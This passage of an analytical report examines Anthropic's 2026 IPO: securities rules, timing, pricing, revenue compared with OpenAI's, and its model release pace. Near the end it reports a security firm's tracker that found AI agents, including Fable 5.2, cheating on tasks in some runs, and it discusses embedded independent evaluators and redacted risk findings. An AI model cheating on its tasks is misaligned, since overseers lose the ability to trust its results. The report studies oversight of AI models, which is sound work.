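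Outside shareholders would have little power to stop a launch. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are tasked with helping the company balance profit against its public purpose.

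### What Anthropic could say about a launch

American law restricts how a company may promote itself before an IPO. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares before it has filed a registration statement, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly. An interview or advertisement that raises interest in the shares can count as an offer even if it never mentions them. If a company makes an offer too early, which lawyers call gun-jumping, the SEC can delay the IPO, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

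The confidential draft that Anthropic submitted in June did not count as a filing for this purpose, so the strictest limits applied until 26 October. The company could still meet large professional investors in private, because since 2019 an SEC rule has let any company gauge their interest before filing. The rule allowed Anthropic's finance chief to answer investors' questions over the summer while its spokespeople declined to comment in public.

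A company also has to keep selling its products while it prepares an IPO, so SEC Rule 169 exempts ordinary factual communication with customers and suppliers, including advertising. The company must have regularly published the same kind of information before, in much the same way, and must intend it for people as customers, not as investors. The exemption does not cover forecasts or information about the offering.

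Opus 5.5 fits this rule easily. It was the sixth Opus model in ten months, and Anthropic announced it much like the others, with test scores, prices and customer comments. A statement that the model would win back market share before the IPO would have been much riskier. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google added the whole text to its prospectus to reduce the legal risk.

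Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted to avoid publicly linking Opus 5.5 to the IPO, whatever its executives said to each other. Anthropic never described the launch as preparation for the listing, but that is weak evidence that it wasn't.

### Why the listing slipped to November

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic raises $65 billion from private investors, at a valuation of $965 billion |
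| 1 June | It announces that it has submitted a draft S-1 confidentially |
| Early September | Reuters reports that the prospectus has slipped to late September |
| 18 September | Reuters reports that the IPO could move past the November midterm elections |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 |
| 10 November | The roadshow begins |
| 18 November | The SEC clears the registration, and Anthropic sets the price at $83 |
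| 19 November | Trading begins on Nasdaq |
| 20 November | The sale closes |

In early June, ABC News' *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026) described Anthropic as racing to list, but by September the listing was running late. The Reuters story that forecast a late-September prospectus and a listing just before the 3 November midterms also put the start of marketing in mid-October at the earliest, according to a reprint, Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026).

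Those dates depended on an SEC requirement that a company make its S-1 public at least 15 days before its roadshow. This gives investors time to study the accounts before executives and bankers start pitching the shares to them. Congress wrote the 15 days into law for "emerging growth companies", which have annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. Anthropic is far too large to qualify, and it did not tick that box on the cover of its S-1. For companies of its size, SEC staff make the 15 days a condition of reviewing a draft confidentially.

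A roadshow starting on 15 October would have needed a public S-1 by 30 September, so Anthropic had until about the end of September to publish one under the original plan, and it missed that deadline. When it did list, 24 days passed between the public S-1 and the first day of trading. With the same gap, Anthropic would have had to publish the S-1 by 9 October to list before the election.

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, and Anthropic (2026) announced the start of the roadshow on 10 November. The 15-day gap was the shortest the requirement allowed.

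Another SEC rule made it sensible to wait for third-quarter results. When the SEC clears a company's registration for an IPO, the accounts in the prospectus generally can't be more than 134 days old. Anthropic could therefore use accounts that ran to 30 June until 11 November, which was late enough for an IPO at the end of October. But once the plan moved past the election, it had only about a week to use them.

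Anthropic's October S-1 contained accounts to the end of June. The roadshow could not begin before 10 November, so Anthropic could not realistically finish it before those accounts expired. The SEC cleared the registration on 18 November, 141 days after the end of June, so Anthropic needed third-quarter accounts by then. It had probably published the S-1 with the older figures to start the 15-day wait while its accountants finished the newer ones.

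Waiting suited investors who were worried about Astra. The June accounts ended two months before OpenAI released it, so they could not show any effect on Anthropic's sales. The third-quarter accounts covered Astra's first four weeks but only the first nine days of Opus 5.5, which was too short a time to affect a quarter's revenue much. At the IPO, investors still had to judge Opus 5.5 mainly by tests, outside spending data and what Anthropic told them.

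### OpenAI's decision to stay private

OpenAI was not competing for the same investors that autumn. On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO and said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together.

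The Straits Times said this took some pressure off the race to go public. It removed one reason for Anthropic to hurry. If both companies had planned to list in the same few weeks, the second might have found that investors had already spent the money they set aside for AI. With OpenAI no longer competing for that money, Anthropic could miss its September date without falling behind its rival.

Staying private also let OpenAI choose which figures to release, while Anthropic had to publish its losses, spending commitments and a long list of risks. An investor comparing the two companies in November had much more bad news to read about Anthropic, even if its finances were no worse.

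By October, other technology companies had dropped out too. *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only company left on a once-busy autumn calendar for technology IPOs. Investors who wanted a new AI stock therefore had little choice. But the other companies had dropped out because markets were nervous, and Anthropic was about to ask investors in those same markets for more money than any company had raised in an IPO before.

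### How the expected valuation fell

In early September people were talking about a valuation of $2 trillion (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Anthropic delays IPO launch*), about twice what private investors had agreed on in May. Expectations later fell to between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Some people thought even that was far too high. In October the research firm New Constructs argued that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

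Estimates can differ this much because nearly all of the value depends on future profits. A value of $2 trillion may be reasonable if Anthropic keeps growing quickly and can charge enough to cover its computing costs, but most of that value disappears if cheaper models force prices down before its computing commitments come due.

Shares in AI companies then fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the midterms. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the exchange where Anthropic planned to list, lost 5.5% that day. One investor now put Anthropic's value nearer $1 trillion. The next day, Reuters reported that potential investors said a backlash against AI could threaten the timing of the IPO. But in September, the two people who told Reuters about a possible delay had said the elections were not expected to affect the offering much.

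Anthropic could have postponed the listing until markets were calmer, because its third-quarter accounts would have remained valid until about the middle of February. It went ahead five days after the sell-off, with some last-minute changes.

*AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic sent banks terms for its listing late on Monday, 9 November, and withdrew them within hours. The terms were for 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each. By the time *Anthropic Reportedly Retracts Nearly $70 Bln IPO Plan* (2026) reported the episode the next day, Anthropic had announced slightly smaller terms of 825 million shares at $70 to $78.

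It isn't clear why the terms changed overnight. The top price fell by only $2, or 2.5%, although the change looked like a loss of nerve. The most the company and selling shareholders could raise within the range fell from about $69 billion to $64 billion.

The new range valued Anthropic at between $1.26 trillion and $1.4 trillion. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, even the top was well short of the $2 trillion that some people had suggested a few weeks earlier. The top was still about 45% above the May valuation. Companies often start with a cautious range so that they can raise the price if demand is strong, which makes a low range in a bad week an unreliable sign of what a company thinks it is worth.

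### The largest IPO in history

Demand was strong. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had set the price at $83, 6% above the top of the range, and increased the number of shares to 980 million.

| Stage | Shares offered or sold | Price per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms withdrawn on 9–10 November | 867 million | $70–80 | $61–69 billion |
| Roadshow, 10 November | 825 million | $70–78 | $58–64 billion |
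| Pricing, 18 November | 980 million | $83 | $81.3 billion |
| Closing, 20 November, with the banks' extra shares | 1,127 million | $83 | $93.5 billion |

SpaceX's IPO in June set the previous record, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised more than that even before the banks took their extra shares.

Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price. Anthropic (2026) named them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. The public and private sales totaled $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, and Anthropic received the rest, about $117.6 billion before fees. Before the IPO, it had raised $141 billion in total.

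The $26 billion is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than its size suggests, because all seven companies make chips or sell computing power, Anthropic's biggest expense. Nvidia, for example, might buy shares partly so that a big user of its chips can keep paying for them. The public sale, which was more than three times as large, is better evidence of what investors without such an interest thought. Parekh reported that Anthropic had planned to set aside 20% of that sale for individual investors.

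Anthropic's shares opened their first day of trading at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price, and briefly rose to $114.99 before falling to about $95 by mid-afternoon. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when the main US share indexes reached their lowest levels in seven months, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Early reports noted that Anthropic's opening jump was bigger than SpaceX's 11% in June, but SpaceX had finished its first day up 19%, a larger gain than Anthropic's.

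A first-day rise pleases new shareholders but also suggests that the company could have charged more. Anthropic would have raised about $16 billion more by selling the same shares at $97. However, a higher price might have put off some of the large investors who agreed to buy a billion shares in a falling market.

Anthropic benefited because its banks bought their extra shares early. In most IPOs, the banks have 30 days to buy up to 15% more shares from the company at the IPO price. They usually sell these shares to investors at the start. If the price then falls, they can buy the shares they owe more cheaply on the market, which also helps to support the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company. Anthropic's banks bought all 147 million extra shares within two days, providing $12.2 billion of the money raised. The following week the shares fell as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's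 *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). If the banks had waited until then, they would have had no reason to pay Anthropic the IPO price of $83.

The shares recovered quickly. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November and reached a record $124.17 on 4 December. TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reported that they were down to $114.44 at 9:47 that morning in New York. The price range in the filing implied about 18 billion shares, including those that employees and others have a right to receive. At $114.44 each, those 18 billion shares were worth about $2.1 trillion, slightly more than the figure people had been discussing in early September. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, on 21 December. Funds that copy the index will then have to buy its shares.

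### Did Opus 5.5 help?

Opus 5.5 may have helped to ease investors' worries about Astra. In September, potential buyers of the shares were asking whether OpenAI would take Anthropic's customers. By early November, the worries they expressed to Reuters were about a backlash against AI, which threatened OpenAI as well. A falling stock market could explain the change equally well, by giving them something bigger to worry about.

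The IPO also provides only weak evidence about how much Anthropic's reputation for caution mattered to buyers. On the day Anthropic set the price, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", Constantin reported. Anthropic still sold its shares above the price range, but most large investors had probably placed their orders before they saw the statement. There is also no sign that launching Opus 5.5 so soon after Amodei's essay reduced demand for the shares.

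Nobody can measure the model's effect from the share price. Anthropic's value rose by about $900 billion between the low in late November and the high on 4 December. If Opus 5.5 had added the $75 billion in the example above, that gain would have been too small to distinguish among movements of that size.

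## Did later revenue figures bear out the investors' worry?

Later revenue figures partly bore out the worry. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, and by September OpenAI was growing faster. But Anthropic's growth had begun to slow before Astra went on sale, and OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn.

In September, investors were comparing July's run rates, which were above $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic was telling prospective investors it had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, compared with $787 million a year earlier. None of these figures covered September, when Astra came out.

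### What the S-1 showed

Anthropic reported first-half revenue of $16.3 billion in its S-1, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). But WallstreetCN's *AI交易裂缝扩大* (2026) noted that two unnamed customers had supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If either changed its plans, Anthropic's revenue could rise or fall substantially for reasons unrelated to Astra.

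Rijo reported that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss was the non-cash charge on Anthropic's convertible notes. For example, a company might borrow $1 million through notes that the lender can exchange for 10,000 shares. If the shares rise from $100 to $250, the notes are worth $2.5 million, and the company records a $1.5 million loss without paying any cash. Mowshowitz considered the notes effectively converted, in which case Anthropic would never have to repay them in cash.

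That leaves a loss of about $8.3 billion. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent over the same six months, so either much of this loss was also non-cash or customers were paying in advance.

The commitments to buy computing power are more serious. The first S-1 left the total blank, and Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic filled in the figure when it amended the S-1 on 2 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Leases with Google and Broadcom make up nearly a third of it, and deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than $100 billion each, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

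On 30 September Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including short-term investments and an unused credit line. The share sales in November added about $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $264 billion, less than a third of its $895 billion in commitments. Anthropic does not have to pay it all at once, but the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company signed these contracts expecting to become much bigger, so slower growth is a problem even when sales are still rising.

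### Anthropic slowed before Astra

The amended S-1 showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when revenue had grown 144%. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so the amount of revenue added is more informative. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) calculated that this also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

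The run rates give a better idea of when the slowdown began. Anthropic's run rate had reached $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The September figure in the table is an estimate. If Anthropic earned about $5.4 billion in July, it must have earned about $11.5 billion in August and September combined. SaaStr calculates that this means growth of roughly 3% to 4% a month.

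| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to late May | $9 billion to $47 billion | About 39% |
| Late May to end of July | $47 billion to $65 billion | About 18% |
| August and September | $65 billion to about $70 billion | About 3–4% |

Monthly growth had halved by the end of July, five weeks before Astra went on sale. Growth then fell again, but Astra was on sale for only 28 of the quarter's 92 days.

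Ramp's data on the heaviest AI spenders also show a drop in August, the month before Astra came out. Ramp has revised its July and August figures upward, and the revised figures show these companies' spending falling 13%, from $9,873 per employee to $8,568. In September it rose to $9,568, recovering most of the drop, though some of that money may have gone to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

Anthropic would have needed another $1.44 billion of revenue in the third quarter to match the amount it added in the second. Astra could explain that whole gap only if Anthropic lost about a fifth of its September revenue to a model that was new that month. That seems unlikely, because large companies take months to change suppliers.

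Lower prices explain a good part of the gap. Nolan quotes the filing's estimate that price reductions on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. SaaStr illustrates the effect with Opus 5.5, but that model was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter. Most of the $600 million probably came from earlier launches, such as Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and from discounts to big customers.

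SaaStr doubts that summer holidays explain much of the gap, which was about 8%. Use of AI falls by about 20% for two weeks around Christmas, which lowers a quarter's revenue by about 3%. But without the $600 million the gap is about 5%, and a long, quiet August could account for a fair amount of that.

Mowshowitz puts more weight on Anthropic's products. He thinks Claude had practical quality problems for a while, and cites Fable's data retention and users' dislike of recent Opus models. He also calls Astra impressive. But an unhappy Claude customer might have left in August for GPT-5.6 or a cheap open model, for reasons unrelated to Astra.

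Anthropic's costs don't suggest that demand was weak. It made an operating loss of about $550 million (Nolan gives $567 million and Deutscher $536 million), after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Deutscher attributes much of the change to a $5 billion cost for computing power, which Anthropic had to buy at short notice and at a premium because it needed more than it had planned. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. A company losing many customers would not normally have to pay extra for computing power, though Anthropic may have used some of it to train new models.

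Excluding donations and stock-based pay, Anthropic's operating profit rose by $300 million to $2.5 billion, but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. Regardless of what OpenAI was doing, the investors who wanted profits sooner had some grounds for concern.

### Why the two companies' figures don't match

Both companies sell partly through cloud providers such as Amazon, and they count those sales differently. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 on Claude through a cloud provider that keeps 16%. Anthropic records $1,000 of revenue and a $160 expense. Under the method OpenAI uses for certain partner sales, Anthropic would record only the $840 it received. Anthropic ends up with $840 either way, but its revenue looks 19% higher under its own method. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice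 depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a reprint of a Reuters story, puts the cloud partners' cut at about 16% and says that half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through them. If half still comes through them, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's total by about 8%.

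The difference is much bigger for OpenAI. In September, news outlets widely reported that its run rate was approaching $70 billion. Mills found that OpenAI had adjusted this figure upward for investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. The figure was about $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. Comparing the $70 billion with July's $40 billion would give growth of 75% in two months, when the real figure was about 25%.

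A 16% share of sales cannot explain a $20 billion adjustment, because OpenAI's partners would have to sell $125 billion of its products a year. They must keep a much larger share, unless the adjustment also covered other things. If they kept 80%, for example, partner sales of $25 billion a year would be enough.

The table compares September run rates under each method. Anthropic's figures are estimates.

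| Counting method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | About $70 billion | Almost $50 billion | About 40% |
| Anthropic's method for both | About $70 billion | Almost $70 billion | Close to zero |
| OpenAI's method for both | About $64 billion | Almost $50 billion | About 30% |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which reassured some investors in September, was partly due to the companies' different accounting methods. Anthropic's method is arguably better for judging which company is winning customers, because it counts everything customers pay, no matter which company bills them. By that measure the two were almost level. But OpenAI's adjusted figure exists only for September, so we can't tell whether it had just caught up or had been close for months.

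Growth rates are safer to compare than totals, as long as each company counts revenue the same way in both quarters. OpenAI's revenue rose about 49%, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while Anthropic's rose 47%. Anthropic took in about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI in both quarters, so its relative lead stayed roughly the same over the third quarter as a whole.

The third-quarter figures probably did bear out the investors' worry. OpenAI's run rate grew by about 25% between July and September, while Anthropic's grew by about 7%. OpenAI's run rate calls for caution, though, because the company calculates it by adding its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, but it would have been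 more than $11 billion if the company had earned at a rate that climbed steadily from $40 billion to $50 billion a year.

Total revenue is also a poor measure of the contest for business customers. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that enterprise sales were a little over half of OpenAI's revenue in the quarter. Much of the rest came from people paying for ChatGPT, and Anthropic barely competes for those customers.

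### What happened in October and November

OpenAI's growth then stopped, and its customers did not increase their spending. Landymore, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the company's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for, which implies a target of about $62 billion.

People inside OpenAI partly blamed the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. But Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* gives the launch date as 17 November, so the model can't explain why October's revenue was flat. OpenAI also mistakenly undercounted most users' use of GPT-6.2 until around 25 November. Some subscribers may therefore have stayed under their limits instead of buying more usage, so November's figure could be slightly low.

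The accounts in Anthropic's amended S-1 stop at the end of September. The best guide to the period after that is customer data from Ramp, which compared one week in late October with one in late September.

| Measure | Week ending 25 September | Week ending 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of token spending | 51.3% | 60.5% |
| OpenAI's share of token spending | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| Anthropic's average price per million tokens | $0.73 | $0.61 |
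| OpenAI's average price per million tokens | $0.80 | $0.46 |

In the month after it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic more than made up the share it appears to have lost since July. Ramp's totals imply that OpenAI's customers still used about 27% more tokens than in September, but spent about 14% less because OpenAI had cut its prices heavily. Anthropic's customers used about 46% more tokens and spent about 28% more.

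Ramp's monthly figures, by contrast, show hardly any change. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that token spending rose from September to October by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. These figures are hard to reconcile with a nine-point swing. The September week was probably unusual, since both companies launched new models midweek and many developers were still trying out Astra. The monthly figures deserve more weight because a full month evens out such short-term effects.

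Anthropic did better at attracting new customers. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, up 1.1 points, while OpenAI stayed at 40.6%. That returned Anthropic's lead to its August level of about 4 points. At least 28.6% of businesses were paying both, almost unchanged from September. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian had put that overlap at 16% early in the year and 8% a year before that. He raised the possibility that companies were only trying out a second supplier and would eventually pick one, but there was no sign of that by October.

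SpaceXAI gained the most, with its share of Ramp's businesses rising from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month. Kharazian expects a three-way race that pushes prices down further. WallstreetCN reported that Goldman Sachs, drawing partly on OpenRouter's data, found that demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold between December 2025 and September, but demand for the expensive frontier models had grown only half as fast.

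Reuters' sources had expected Anthropic's run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching that from about $70 billion in September would take growth of roughly 13% a month. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but October's 0.5% growth on Ramp was far below that pace. To reach $100 billion, revenue from customers outside Ramp's sample would have to grow much faster.

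### How much was Astra's doing?

Astra probably cost Anthropic some revenue in September, but not much. Price reductions account for $600 million of the third-quarter gap, leaving about $840 million. Even if Astra caused all of that, the loss would be only about 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. The slow August and customers' complaints about Claude must account for some of it, so the loss from Astra was probably well below 5%.

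This estimate separates price cuts from competition somewhat too sharply, since Anthropic may have given discounts to keep customers who were threatening to leave for OpenAI. If so, some of the $600 million is also a cost of competing with OpenAI, though not necessarily with Astra. Fable 5.1, for instance, became cheaper two days before Astra appeared.

Astra's benefit to OpenAI is easier to see, but it doesn't explain all of the company's growth either. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in July, and some of its growth since then came from consumers. The stall in October and November also suggests that part of September's jump came from curiosity about a new model, or that lower prices offset the gains from increased use.

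It is even harder to isolate the effect of Opus 5.5. The third-quarter accounts include too little revenue from it to be useful. In October Anthropic gained customers while OpenAI did not, as one would expect if the model had succeeded. But OpenAI released its half-price Sol on the same day as Opus 5.5, which could have lowered OpenAI's share of spending even if nobody had preferred the new Claude. Weekly and monthly totals can't separate the effects of the two launches. That would require following individual companies that use both suppliers to see which jobs they moved.

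The evidence that falling prices affected both companies is much stronger. According to Kharazian, the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in the month to October, while businesses' total AI spending rose by only 1.65%. Rike and Buchanan reported in their 9 October issue that Anthropic had cut the price of its smallest model by 90% with Haiku 5.5, to match OpenAI's Luna. Kharazian (2026) had warned that month, in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, that cheap, capable models would threaten revenue growth at both companies. In September, some investors had told Reuters that cheap open models might challenge Anthropic more than OpenAI did. They were closer to right than the investors who worried about Astra, although much of the price cutting came from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves.

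## Has Anthropic slowed its own releases since September?

By early December 2026 Anthropic had not slowed its releases. It launched two new versions of its large models in the twelve weeks after Amodei's essay of 12 September, the same number as in the twelve weeks before. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, did about twice as well as Opus 5.5 on a test of paid work. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay, but it affects a model that Anthropic will not start training before January.

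### The release record of 2026

The table lists the year's launches of Opus models and of the more powerful Fable and Mythos class.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Days since the previous launch in the table | Days since the last model of the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | – | 73 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 61 | First of its class |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 9 | 70 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 42 |
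| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 | 63 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 45 | 57 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 | 84 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 60 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 48 | 69 |

Up to 1 September, these launches came about 35 days apart on average. The two since then came after gaps of 21 and 48 days, which also average about 35. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in the same period, so it replaced its whole range within seven weeks.

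The only hint of a slower pace is in the Opus line. By 5 December, customers had gone 74 days without a new Opus model, one day longer than the longest gap in the table. With so few launches to compare, one extra day is very weak evidence of a slowdown.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days, the biggest interruption of the year, evidently because of a government order rather than to pace its releases. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define.

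Launch dates are only part of the answer, because Amodei's request was about capabilities, and Fable 5.2 was more than a small improvement.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on Monday 9 November, the day before its roadshow began, so its executives had a new best model to show investors that week.

The clearest gain was on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. If Opus 5.5 and Astra were the best models in September, the best score rose by about 18 points in the eleven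 months to September and by another 20 in the next seven weeks.

Some of that jump comes from comparing a Fable model with a cheaper Opus model. The improvement was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools and Opus 5.5 had scored 67.7%. Fable 5.2's work would still have disappointed a client on almost six projects out of ten. Even so, this looks like the kind of progress Amodei had wanted companies to slow down.

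Anthropic may have finished much of the work on Fable 5.2 before the essay. Users on X thought they spotted the model on 18 September, 52 days before its launch. If they were right, Anthropic may have spent longer testing it than a company in a hurry would have, or it may have been waiting for the roadshow.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, which covers help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that tests for such risks would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

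Gray Swan, a security startup, measured how often AI agents cheat on their tasks in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about twice as often, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs. OpenAI's model came out eight days after Fable 5.2, so Anthropic could not have used it as a benchmark. But its lower rate suggests more alignment work could have made Fable 5.2 noticeably more honest.

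### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has begun to keep the one firm promise in the September essay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which had already tested Opus 5.5. The company was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the website that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

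METR sent six people, who got company computers and a place to work. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), they also got almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

Anthropic's stated rules for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. METR fits these rules well because it takes no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, so Accenture fits them less well.

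Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can then disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's work on Opus 5.5, when Anthropic could edit the summary of the findings.

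METR published two reports on 5 November. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the dates of that work as 12 August to 29 October. METR therefore started a month before Amodei's essay and did most of the work before Anthropic announced the new access. Its next reports will be a better test of what embedded evaluators can do.

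The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It drew on interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees and on internal data about test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It measured progress with an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with their rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

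METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With other developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later improvement. It could also mean other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

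Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be different. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

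Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work went. If people did as much work as before and Claude's 26% came on top, the total would be up by only about a third (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35). To double the pace, Claude would probably also have to speed up the work people still led. This is plausible, because by June Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

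Readers cannot check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company explained that this information could speed up other AI developers. That would be a good reason to withhold it whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or only wanted to protect its trade secrets.

METR's other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

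METR could judge this because it had read the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the public one, in which Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

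Someone who read only the public version would have been more reassured than Anthropic was, although a speedup of 1.97 is technically "not yet" two and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic still chose what to leave out of its safety documents. The difference between the two versions was a good example, and the public learned of it because METR could see both.

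In a review published in May, before it had desks at Anthropic, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the risk.

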